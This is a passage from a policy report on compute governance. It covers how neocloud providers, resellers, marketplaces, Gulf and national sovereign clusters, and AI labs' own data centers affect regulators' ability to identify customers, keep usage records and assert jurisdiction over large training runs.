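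| Lambda | Sells the computing and probably runs the chips | That Anthropic is the customer, and how many chips it has and when | Anthropic's access to the cluster |
| Anthropic | Trains and runs Claude | What each job is for, and the account details of Claude's users | One training run or one user |

Lambda is the natural company for a regulator to approach because it is the only one of Anthropic's three suppliers at the site that deals with Anthropic directly, and it could end Anthropic's access without shutting down a building. But Lambda may not see much of Anthropic's work, especially if it rents out whole servers and leaves the software to Anthropic. Hut 8 could stop everything by cutting the power, but it may have no contractual right to do so, and it would know the least of the three about any reason to do it.

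Lambda would have a strong reason not to use its power to cut Anthropic off, however. The contract's $35 billion in revenue is nearly three times the $12 billion valuation that Lambda was discussing with investors. Acting on a suspicion would risk Lambda's survival, and its lenders would probably object. A large hyperscaler could survive losing a customer. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to act as enforcers, but a neocloud with one dominant customer would probably need a direct legal order to do so, and perhaps protection from being sued for obeying it.

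Nvidia knows a good deal about who has its chips, which would be useful to a regulator, but it profits at several points in the chain if the cluster stays busy.

### When the customer is a hyperscaler

The largest customers of some neoclouds are hyperscalers, which use them as extra capacity when demand jumps or chips run short, according to a Gartner article in Computer Weekly. In 2025, for example, Lambda agreed to supply Microsoft with computing power from tens of thousands of Nvidia processors.

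Suppose Microsoft then rents some of those chips to a developer through Azure. Lambda's customer is Microsoft, so a know-your-customer check by Lambda would correctly identify Microsoft as a well-known American company but reveal nothing about the developer. Microsoft has the developer's name, payment details and usage, and can close that one account, whereas Lambda could probably only cut off Microsoft's whole block of chips.

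This arrangement does little harm to monitoring if the law makes whichever company deals with the final customer responsible for the check. If the law instead makes the company that owns or runs the hardware responsible, the duty falls on Lambda, which can't fulfill it. A badly drafted rule could also let each company assume that the other had done the check.

The chain may soon get longer. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Compute* estimates that Meta signed up for more than 5 gigawatts of cloud and leased data-center capacity in the first half of 2026. It also expected Meta to start selling some of its compute, beginning with a deal of about $10 billion with Anthropic. If this forecast is right, an Anthropic model could run on chips that Meta rents from a neocloud, housed in a building owned by another company. Meta would also need to start checking customers, which it has had little reason to do while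 using its compute itself.

### Resellers and marketplaces

Resellers add another company between the chips and the customer. They have long sold hardware and software to businesses, and some now place clients with neoclouds for a commission. Haranas and Martin (2026), in *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals*, found that Nebius and another GPU cloud, Vultr, were investing in these resellers. Chris Campbell of the reseller World Wide Technology gave them the example of a client renting 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips for a year at $5 an hour each. The client would pay about $45 million, and a 5% commission would be a couple of million dollars.

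That is an ordinary business deal, yet it involves a lot of compute. Nvidia rates the B300 at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. With the 34% utilization that Heim and colleagues assumed, the client would get

1,000 chips × 31.5 million seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.34 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 executive order. A developer could pass the threshold with five such deals through different resellers, though splitting the work would make it less efficient and the result would take a year. If the reseller only makes the introduction, the neocloud still signs up the client and can check who it is. If the reseller buys the computing and resells it, the neocloud may know only the reseller.

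Marketplaces go further and offer machines from many owners through one website. Shadeform, which SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* rates bronze, works this way. The marketplace can close a customer's account but may know little about what the rented machine is doing. The machine belongs to another company, which can usually switch it off but may not know who is renting it.

Even customers can find marketplaces opaque. Users told Nanos and colleagues that renting a single machine through some of them was like playing Russian roulette, because so many of its parts might be faulty. This makes marketplaces a poor choice for frontier training. They matter more for people who want to run or modify an existing model, because one machine may be enough and they can rent it for a few hours. A scheme with a threshold near the frontier would miss these customers by design.

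### Many operators, few large customers

The number of neoclouds can grow while many of their customers stay the same, as Anthropic's reported suppliers show. The table below lists the main cloud commitments that news reports had attributed to Anthropic by September 2026.

| Supplier | Kind of company | Reported commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Hyperscaler | Over $100 billion over 10 years |
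| Fluidstack | Neocloud | $50 billion |
| Nscale | Neocloud | $45 billion over six years |
| SpaceX | Company renting out its own AI data centers | About $45 billion |
| Lambda | Neocloud | $35 billion |
| Volta Infra Holdings | Start-up founded in January 2026 | $10 billion over six years |

The four younger cloud companies account for $140 billion of this. Money from one AI deal often helps to fund another, and Financial Express warns that the headline values don't always represent separate spending. Still, the amounts show that a single lab's demand can turn several small companies into large operators. Volta was about seven months old when Anthropic signed a deal with it for computing from a data center in Norway.

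A regulator that mainly wants to supervise Anthropic can handle this fairly easily, because it already knows who Anthropic is and can require a list of its suppliers. Cloud-level checks would then confirm what the lab reports, but less well than in 2023, because no single supplier can see all of Anthropic's compute. Each supplier would report a part, and somebody would have to add up the parts without double-counting chips that one supplier rents from another.

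The additional operators matter more to a regulator looking for a developer it has never heard of, because it would need every sizable neocloud to recognize an unusual customer. Most neocloud capacity goes to famous companies, but this is only partly reassuring. CoreWeave's recent customers include the design company Canva, the newsletter platform Substack and several small AI companies. As neoclouds seek more customers like these, their customer lists will probably become longer and less familiar.

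### Forecasts of consolidation

Gartner forecast in October 2026 that more than 80% of neoclouds would cease independent operations by 2030, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). If that applied to all 209 providers on SemiAnalysis's list, about 40 would remain independent, though the list also includes other kinds of providers and new companies could join it.

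The forecast comes from comparing costs with revenue. Gartner calculates that the owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending, their financing costs and a 12% return. It expects their revenue to reach at most $3.6 trillion. Hyperscalers could absorb losses for years with money from their other businesses, but neoclouds have little other income. Gartner also expects spending on rented AI infrastructure to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, which it considers too slow for most providers to earn back their investment before newer chips replace the current ones.

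In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had $207 million in operating income but $846 million in interest costs, and it lost $709 million overall. Its debt was close to $47 billion, and executives did not expect an adjusted profit until the first half of 2028, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble After Gartner Forecasts 80% Of Neocloud Market* reported that on the day of Gartner's forecast, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds traded at distressed prices and its shares fell by as much as 17%. Intrator called the market irrational and said the company's orders would more than cover its debts.

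Other neoclouds face similar pressure. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for the market in riskier bonds to reopen. The research firm GlobalData told IT-Online that neoclouds without strong financial backing would have to merge or find a buyer. It said the planned share listings of Lambda and Nscale would make it easier for neoclouds to raise money if they succeeded and would speed up consolidation if they failed.

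There is also good evidence that demand will keep neoclouds in business. CoreWeave's signed orders rose from $104 billion in June 2026 to $132.5 billion in September, and Intrator said that qualified demand was ten times the capacity available through 2027. He had an incentive to sound confident, but rental prices also suggest strong demand. CoreWeave says rents for its older chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter, which would be unlikely in a glut. Chips may therefore earn money for longer than Gartner assumes.

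Gartner's revenue forecasts may also be too low. In June 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that neoclouds would take 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion. CoreWeave expects annualized revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion by the end of 2026, and the Nscale contract should bring in $7.5 billion a year. Together, those two companies would reach more than half of Gartner's 2030 figure for all neoclouds.

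ServerNews' *Объём мирового рынка неооблаков достигнет $400 млрд к 2031 году* reports that Synergy Research Group put neocloud revenue at over $25 billion in 2025 and expected it to grow by 58% a year. At that rate, revenue would reach nearly $250 billion in 2030, more than four times Gartner's figure. The two firms may define the market differently, but a gap that large makes it hard to trust any precise forecast of how many neoclouds will survive.

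Gartner analyst David Smith said a week after the October forecast that companies would be using "more cloud vendors, not less", partly because governments and businesses want computing under local control. IT Brew's *Say goodbye to cloud ‘super vendor’ supremacy* (2026) reports that he also expected at least one hyperscaler to need a financial bailout by 2028.

Both forecasts can be right if many small neoclouds fail or merge while a few become very large. That would suit a regulator in the long run, but in the next few years the regulator would have to deal with companies opening, closing and changing owners at the same time.

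### What happens to the records

An investigation into who rented a cluster might start years after the rental, and by then the provider that kept the records may no longer exist.

A takeover is the easier case. The buyer wants the customers, so it will normally take over their contracts and account details, and the regulator will have one fewer company to ask. Old usage logs are more at risk, because the buyer may move the customers to its own systems and have no commercial use for the logs.

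Bankruptcy is more dangerous for the records. Lenders will want to sell the chips and running contracts, or find a new operator for them, quickly. They have little reason to keep logs of past use, which are worth almost nothing to them and cost money to store. Nvidia's lease in Texas lasts 15 years, probably far longer than Anthropic's contract with Lambda. If Lambda failed, Nvidia could install another cloud company in the same building and Anthropic might carry on with little interruption, but the new operator would have no record of earlier use.

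If a GPU cloud fails, investigators could probably reconstruct its largest rentals from documents held by the customer, the lender and Nvidia. But a customer that rented a few hundred chips for a month might appear only in the failed company's billing system. A record-keeping rule would therefore need to require a provider to set aside money for keeping its logs while it still has funds, and to hand the logs to someone before it closes.

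## Gulf and national clusters, and whose law reaches them

A regulator can use a provider's records only if it has the legal power to demand them, and that power is harder to secure when the cluster is in another country. Many governments now sponsor AI data centers at home, partly to depend less on foreign companies and foreign law. So far, this has taken less compute out of American reach than the word "sovereign" suggests, because American companies run many of the most expensive sites abroad and American export rules apply to nearly all of the advanced chips. The largest Gulf projects are also still mostly plans.

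### Where the building stands and who runs it

A state can claim authority over a data center on two main grounds. Under the territorial principle, which depends on where the building stands, it can regulate conduct inside its borders or with substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, which depends on where the operator is based, it can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

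A data center can be subject to the laws of both the country where it stands and the country where its operator is based, as Microsoft's data center in Dublin was. In December 2013, an American judge issued a warrant for a customer's emails stored there. The United States claimed authority because Microsoft is an American company, while Ireland had authority because the servers were on Irish soil. Microsoft fought the warrant as far as the Supreme Court. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, which requires American providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it. Irish and European law still applied to the data center.

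A government can have legal authority over a data center without being able to control it. The CLOUD Act helps investigators get data, but a government that wanted to stop a training run in Dublin would need another law and someone able to carry out the order. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and change it. The host country can send police or cut the power, but if only the foreign operator's staff can log in to the cluster, the host may be unable to stop one job without stopping everything.

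American export controls also apply to chips after they leave the country, according to a law firm's advisory on Mondaq, a legal news site. Even a foreign data center company can therefore be liable if it knowingly buys chips exported without a required license. This matters most where neither the site nor the operator is American, as at a cluster that a Gulf company runs for itself.

### A study of 775 projects outside the United States

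In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a foreign government has a claim to authority over a data center because of who operates it. They searched 193 countries in the second and third quarters of 2024 and found 775 projects in 123 of them. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", searched by hand where the result was unclear, and reviewed all the data themselves before entering it. The sources were news articles, government announcements and industry reports.

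The projects, some running and some only planned, include data centers, supercomputers and clouds. Their combined value is $360 billion. Few sources disclosed how many chips a project had, so Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for compute. The table below gives their results by the operator's nationality. The figures are rounded, so some columns don't add up to 100%.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
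|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but those projects made up almost half of the total value. The average American-run project was worth about four times as much as the average of the others. Counting buildings would therefore badly understate how much foreign compute American law can reach.

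Chinese companies had a much smaller presence abroad. They were the only identified operators by value in eight countries, compared with 26 for American companies, and their projects were concentrated in Africa and South Asia. Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operated about 53% of the investment, but they count Chinese companies as foreign even inside China. Chinese companies operated five percent of the investment, with four percentage points inside China and one outside. Counting those four points as domestic gives about 49% foreign and 15% domestic.

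The study's largest weakness is that 53% of projects, with 36% of the investment, have no identified operator. American companies' share of investment would stay at 48% if they ran none of these projects and rise to 84% if they ran all of them. Richardson and colleagues think they may have underestimated the American role, because American companies account for about 75% of the investment with a known operator.

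The true figure is probably closer to the bottom of that range, because the search for operators started from a list of well-known companies, 22 of them American or Chinese and only four from anywhere else. A ministry or local telephone company running its own servers was probably more likely to end up in the "not identified" row. The American list also included Equinix, which is mainly a landlord and usually can't switch off one customer's rented chips.

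Investment is a rough measure of compute too. Large buyers get discounts, construction costs differ between countries, and a data center for ordinary business software can be expensive without containing many AI chips. The study also counted planned projects at their announced value, although 12% of all the projects had reported setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. Information about China was especially scarce.

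Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States. Adding the American-run share of the rest gives the fraction over which the United States might claim authority:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 76%

Epoch AI's totals for AI chips, 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, are a better starting point than Synergy's broader figure. American companies ran 56% of the study's AI projects by value. If they run the same share of the compute outside the United States and China, and none of the compute in China, the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 82% of the total. Both results are estimates of legal claims, and a claim may be worth little if the host country resists it.

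The data also stop before the Gulf deals of 2025, which are large enough to change the results. For example, adding the $30 billion first phase of Stargate UAE to the study would put the American share of investment at 52% if its operator counts as American and 44% if it counts as Emirati.

### Stargate UAE and G42

*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026) distinguishes two overlapping projects in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centers near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The rest of the campus is still only planned.

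The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. In May, the Emirati ambassador to Washington said the first chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By August, Khazna, the company building the data centers, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment. One of its executives said it would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, The National still described the first phase's progress as unclear, so the safest assumption is that no capacity is working yet.

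Even that first gigawatt would be a large increase for the UAE, whose data centers together used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of roughly 340 megawatts.

War has made the rest of the plan less certain. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September that the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

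If the compute were dispersed, outside monitors could more easily overlook a dozen smaller sites, some inside mountains, than one large campus. Dispersed sites would also be less useful for the largest training runs.

G42 leads Stargate UAE, and Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. But when the partners announced the project in May 2025, they said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. If they do, American companies will run the cluster day to day on Emirati soil, and the US and UAE governments will both have a direct claim to authority over it. The expected users include OpenAI and its customers in the UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

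#### Chips and conditions

The US Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It made the decision on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). By Nvidia's rated speeds, each allowance equals roughly 80,000 H100s. By Heim and colleagues' estimate, either company could therefore complete a run of 10^26 operations within 90 days if it put its full allowance in one well-run cluster.

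G42's allowance would still fill only part of the Abu Dhabi site. Humain expects about 6,000 of Nvidia's closely related B300 chips to need 14 megawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would use about 80 megawatts, less than half of the site's first 200 megawatts. American companies could apply for their own licenses, but the process could take months.

In July 2026, the United States removed much of that obstacle. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows Emirati government agencies and approved companies to receive advanced AI chips without a license. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the approved American companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are approved for 270 days. To remain approved after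 6 April 2027, they must either become US companies or apply individually.

Other Emirati companies still need a license unless the Commerce Department approves them by name, based partly on their record of following export rules. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, disputes press reports that the UAE no longer needs licenses. The final recipient and every end user of a license-free shipment must be on the approved list. This requirement probably does not cover G42's cloud customers, because a company that rents computing over the internet never receives a chip.

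The conditions on the 2025 approval are harder to assess. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that the department will monitor compliance, but it does not describe the requirements. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the mandate vague and wants the department to publish the terms. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether G42 has to report its customers, the locations of its chips or only security breaches. It is also unclear whether the 2025 conditions cover chips that G42 has bought without a license since July.

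Washington did get other commitments from the UAE, which agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to Reuters. The Commerce Department also has an export control officer in the country, who works with local authorities on shipments of sensitive technology. These measures help keep chips away from China, but they do not require anyone to tell a regulator when a customer in Abu Dhabi starts a large training run.

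G42's proposed change of nationality could matter more. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American investors. The United States could then regulate G42 as a domestic company, and that authority would outlast any condition attached to a particular shipment. But incorporating in the United States would not by itself change who manages the clusters in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati government could still give those managers orders.

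### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Humain is the Saudi state's main AI company. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports that the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, has owned 51% of the company since 1 November 2026. Saudi Aramco, the mostly state-owned oil company, owns the other 49%. Another state body, the National Infrastructure Fund, is lending Humain up to $667 million for chips and power connections.

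Humain's plans are far ahead of its construction. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) gives its targets as 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. How much Humain already runs is less clear. In October, it expanded its order from Nvidia to as much as 84 megawatts of computing (about 27,000 chips), which is 5% of the 2027 target. The first 14 megawatts, for Humain's own cloud, are due in the last quarter of 2026 and the rest from mid-2027.

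The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says that 50 of the planned 84 megawatts are for an American customer, which Humain has not named. A Saudi or American regulator could presumably identify the customer, but other governments would have to ask one of those regulators.

Humain is also developing a campus at Oxagon, an industrial area on the Red Sea, with DataVolt, which builds and runs digital infrastructure. They plan 1.5 gigawatts of capacity, and the first 100 megawatts are under construction, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The neocloud Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 of those 100 megawatts from late 2027.

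DataVolt is to own and operate the site, but Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reports that Nebius is expected to install the Nvidia equipment there and use it to serve customers around the world. Nebius would know who those customers were and could cut them off. Saudi Arabia would have authority over the building and the Netherlands over Nebius, while the United States would have some control over the chips. Humain might know nothing about the customers, even though the campus is part of a national AI program.

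The United States has kept more control over new chips for Saudi Arabia than over those for the UAE. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that no other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's license-free status. Humain's 2025 approval sets its allowance in GB300 equivalents, and about 21,000 of the chips it has ordered are from Nvidia's much faster Vera Rubin generation, so the full order could exceed the allowance. The Commerce Department would then have another chance to set conditions before the chips arrive.

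### Public clusters in Europe, Britain and India

Elsewhere, governments often have a more direct say over who uses the compute. EuroHPC's public supercomputers already include JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Researchers and companies apply for computing time, and EuroHPC decides which projects get it. Applicants must say what their projects are for, which gives EuroHPC more information than a cloud company needs for billing.

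The proposed AI gigafactories would be much larger. In April 2025, the European Commission planned up to five, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and €20 billion to help fund them. Richardson and colleagues note that the Commission presented domestic data centers as essential to European sovereignty. But the gigafactories were to be partnerships with private companies, which would want to sell capacity to recover their investment. A public body could choose which projects use its share of the computing time, while the private operator would handle all other customers. These figures are announced plans and should be treated with some caution, since a quarter of the French and Dutch projects in the study had reported setbacks.

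The United Kingdom already has a smaller public cluster running, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the government allocates time on it to research projects that apply. The territory, operator and access rules are all British. American law still applies to the export of the chips, but no American cloud company helps run them.

India uses private companies instead. Under the IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, the government selects cloud providers and pays part of the bill for the start-ups, researchers and other users it accepts. By late 2025, it said about 38,000 chips were available this way. Its records may show who got a subsidy and why, while each provider knows how the customer used the chips. The providers can usually also sell computing outside the program, where the government's access rules don't apply.

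None of the public clusters now running is well suited to secret frontier training. Under Heim and colleagues' assumptions, JUPITER would need about 225 days to reach 10^26 operations, and Isambard-AI about two years and nine months, even if each did nothing else. India's chips are spread across several providers. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips could reach 10^26 operations in under two months, so the access rules would matter far more if Europe builds gigafactories.

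Richardson and colleagues also found more than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa that had no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Many operators were unknown, so some of these projects may turn out to have an American or Chinese one. Supervising the rest would be largely up to the host government once the chips were in place.

### When a national cluster takes compute out of reach

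Whether a sovereign cluster escapes a foreign regulator depends on what it replaces and who runs it. If a French company trains its models on Microsoft's servers in Virginia, the United States has authority over both the building and the operator. If the company moves to a French-run cluster near Paris, the United States loses authority over both and keeps only its export rules for the chips. If it moves to a Microsoft data center near Paris instead, authority over the building shifts to France, but the United States can still regulate Microsoft.

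The table applies the same distinction to four of the clusters. The United States has some hold on the chips in all of them.

| Cluster | Territory | Company or body running the chips | Effect on American oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, if run as announced | UAE | OpenAI and Oracle (American) | Emirati authority comes on top of American authority |
| G42's own clusters | UAE | G42 (Emirati for now) | Depends mainly on chip conditions |
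| Nebius at Oxagon, as planned | Saudi Arabia | Nebius (Dutch) | Depends mainly on chip conditions |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | University of Bristol (British) | Depends mainly on chip conditions and British cooperation |

The United States can also seek information through a cluster's customer. If OpenAI trains a model on G42's chips, American authorities can ask OpenAI about it directly. The hardest compute for them to reach is therefore in foreign-run clusters abroad that serve foreign developers. Their remaining power there is over the chips, and it is greatest before delivery. They can block further shipments or punish violations of export conditions, but they can't normally log in and stop a job. Congress has been considering location checks for exported chips, which could show that a chip had moved but not what it was doing.

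The same project can be a clear gain for the host country. If a Saudi company moves its work from Virginia to Riyadh, the Saudi government gets direct authority over compute it could not inspect before. This is true even if an American company runs the new cluster, though the United States could then order that company to hand over records or stop serving a customer.

Having two authorities could improve oversight, because one may notice what the other misses. But they could also give the operator contradictory orders. If the US government demanded a customer's records and the host government forbade their release, the company would have to break one country's law. Richardson and colleagues expect that governments will have to negotiate such claims, as some did over access to data after the CLOUD Act. An agreement made before a large cluster opens would be much more useful than one made during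 an emergency, when a training run could finish while governments are still negotiating.

If two governments share authority, it could also happen that neither takes charge. An Emirati regulator might assume that the Commerce Department is checking G42's customers, while the department concentrates on keeping chips out of China. A workable agreement would need to specify which government receives the usage records, which can order a shutdown, and how quickly it must tell the other.

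### The state as owner, customer and supervisor

All these arrangements become less reliable if the government supervising a cluster also wants it to succeed. The government may then gain from a false report, as a technology company may when it reports on its own AI work.

In the UAE, the national security adviser controls G42, and government agencies are expected to use Stargate UAE. On 2 November 2026, the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 to use AI in planning oil production, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). That use is commercial and probably takes little compute by frontier standards. But if G42 reported a secret military project to an Emirati regulator, it would be reporting one part of the government to another, and the regulator would have little power to object.

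The July export rule gives outsiders the least help in this case. G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless the company meets further conditions, but the approval for Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry, has no such deadline. Reuters also reports that officials are considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. Protecting those sites from missiles is reasonable, but foreign inspectors would probably find them the hardest to visit.

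Public ownership is less of a problem where the bodies involved are separate and open to scrutiny. A university runs Isambard-AI, outside researchers use it, and Parliament and public auditors can ask how the money was spent. The British government still has an interest in the cluster's success, but many more people could notice misuse. EuroHPC has a further safeguard because its many member countries would be unlikely to agree to keep one member's project secret.

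A foreign government can act as an outside check on a state-owned cluster, but it may have interests of its own. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and fought alongside it against Iran. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats in Congress see a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company's executives.

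Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, questioned the July rule, saying that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but that this did not necessarily show it could keep a data center secure. Published security terms and inspections by people who do not report to either government's trade negotiators would be better evidence.

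## Data centers built by or for AI labs

When an AI lab runs its own chips, no cloud company keeps billing records, checks the lab's identity or can refuse it service. Labs run their own chips less often than the announcements suggest. Google, Meta and SpaceX train models on chips they own, but Oracle still runs the chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. SpaceX now rents much of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a company other than the user now keeps records for those chips. Anthropic, meanwhile, plans to control many of its own chips.

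### Why a cloud bill is useful evidence

A cloud bill is good evidence of how much compute a customer got because two companies with opposite interests have agreed on it. The customer won't pay for chips it didn't get, and the provider won't charge for fewer than it supplied. A lab with its own cluster still records which team used which chips, because it has to share them out. But nobody outside the lab has a reason to dispute those records.

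Epoch AI could check its estimate of OpenAI's compute use against reported cloud spending. Google DeepMind mostly uses its parent company's chips, so there is no similar spending to check against, and Epoch's estimate for it has a much wider range.

When a lab runs its own data centers, no outside cloud company checks its identity or can refuse to serve it. The missing identity check matters little because the regulator already knows who the lab is. The loss of an outside company that can refuse matters more, because the person who runs a lab's data centers usually answers to the same chief executive as the person who wants to train the model. Of the four roles that Heim and colleagues gave to compute providers, securing the model is the only one that a lab has as much reason to perform as a cloud company does, because the lab would suffer most from a theft.

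### Treating in-house use as a sale

Heim and colleagues wanted the same duties to apply to in-house compute. They preferred the term "compute provider" to "cloud" partly to include companies such as Meta, which mostly supply their own compute.

Such a rule would have to apply to the cluster, because an in-house user signs no contract. It would also have to keep applying when companies reorganize. SpaceX and xAI were separate companies until they merged in February 2026, in a deal valued at $1.25 trillion (Nairametrics, *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion*, 2026). If the rule had covered only sales between companies, it would have stopped applying that month to any compute that one supplied to the other.

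The lab would then have to measure its own compute use. For each large job, it would log the number of chips and the hours they ran, estimate the total FLOP as a cloud company would, and report any job that crossed the threshold. This is technically easy, since the lab already needs most of the data to run the cluster.

Making the log trustworthy is much harder. An inspector could check whether its total compute was about right by comparing it with the site's electricity use and the lab's chip purchases. But if a lab logged one large training run as ten small experiments, the totals would still match, because the run would use the same chips and power. To catch this, the inspector would need the cluster's raw job records, data on which chips were exchanging traffic, or an employee willing to report it.

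Tax authorities have a similar problem when one part of a multinational company sells to another. They require the company to price and document the sale as if the two parts were unrelated companies. This gives inspectors something to examine, though companies still shift a lot of profit. A rule for in-house compute would probably work about as well, catching carelessness and crude evasion but not skilled evasion by a determined lab.

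The rule also couldn't recreate an outside company's ability to say no. The regulator would have to provide that check itself, for example by requiring the lab to give several weeks' notice before a large run to leave time for objections.

### Who owns, runs and uses the chips

The table below lists cases roughly from most to least integrated. The last column shows whether any company other than the user would have records of how much compute the user consumed.

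| Fleet or site | Who owns or leases the chips | Who runs them | Who uses them | Outside company with usage records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's in-house compute | Google | Google | DeepMind and other Google services | None |
| Meta's own fleet | Meta | Meta | Meta | None |
| Colossus 2, the part used for Grok | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | None |
| Anthropic's own sites, as planned | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably none |
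| Stargate in Abilene | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI | Oracle |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic | SpaceX |

Google and Meta have run their own AI data centers for years, so they are a gap in the original proposals more than a sign that the cloud chokepoint is weakening. They are the largest gap, because together they owned more than a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though Google rents out part of its fleet. Neither is completely self-sufficient. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Meta has rented compute from Google and CoreWeave, and that other investors will share ownership of Hyperion, one of Meta's planned data centers. Those investors would know what the site cost but have little reason to know which models Meta trained there.

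OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses, even at its Stargate sites. In Abilene, where Crusoe builds the campus, Oracle has the billing records and can cut off OpenAI's access, as in any other cloud contract. Epoch expects OpenAI to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and other companies will have records of most of that spending.

It is important that this arrangement lasts because Stargate is planned to be so large. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that commitments had passed the original target of 10 gigawatts before OpenAI announced another 3 gigawatts in Georgia and 8 in Ohio. The total is at least 21 gigawatts, about 11 times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If OpenAI bought and ran the chips at the newer Stargate sites itself, most of its compute could eventually have no outside company keeping records of it.

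### Anthropic's plans to control its own chips

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026, describes a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners will provide the land and power and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, cites the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic will control the chips and the buildings will follow its specifications. About a dozen data centers are under construction across North America. One of them, Hut 8's River Bend site in Louisiana, should supply about 245 megawatts when it opens in 2027.

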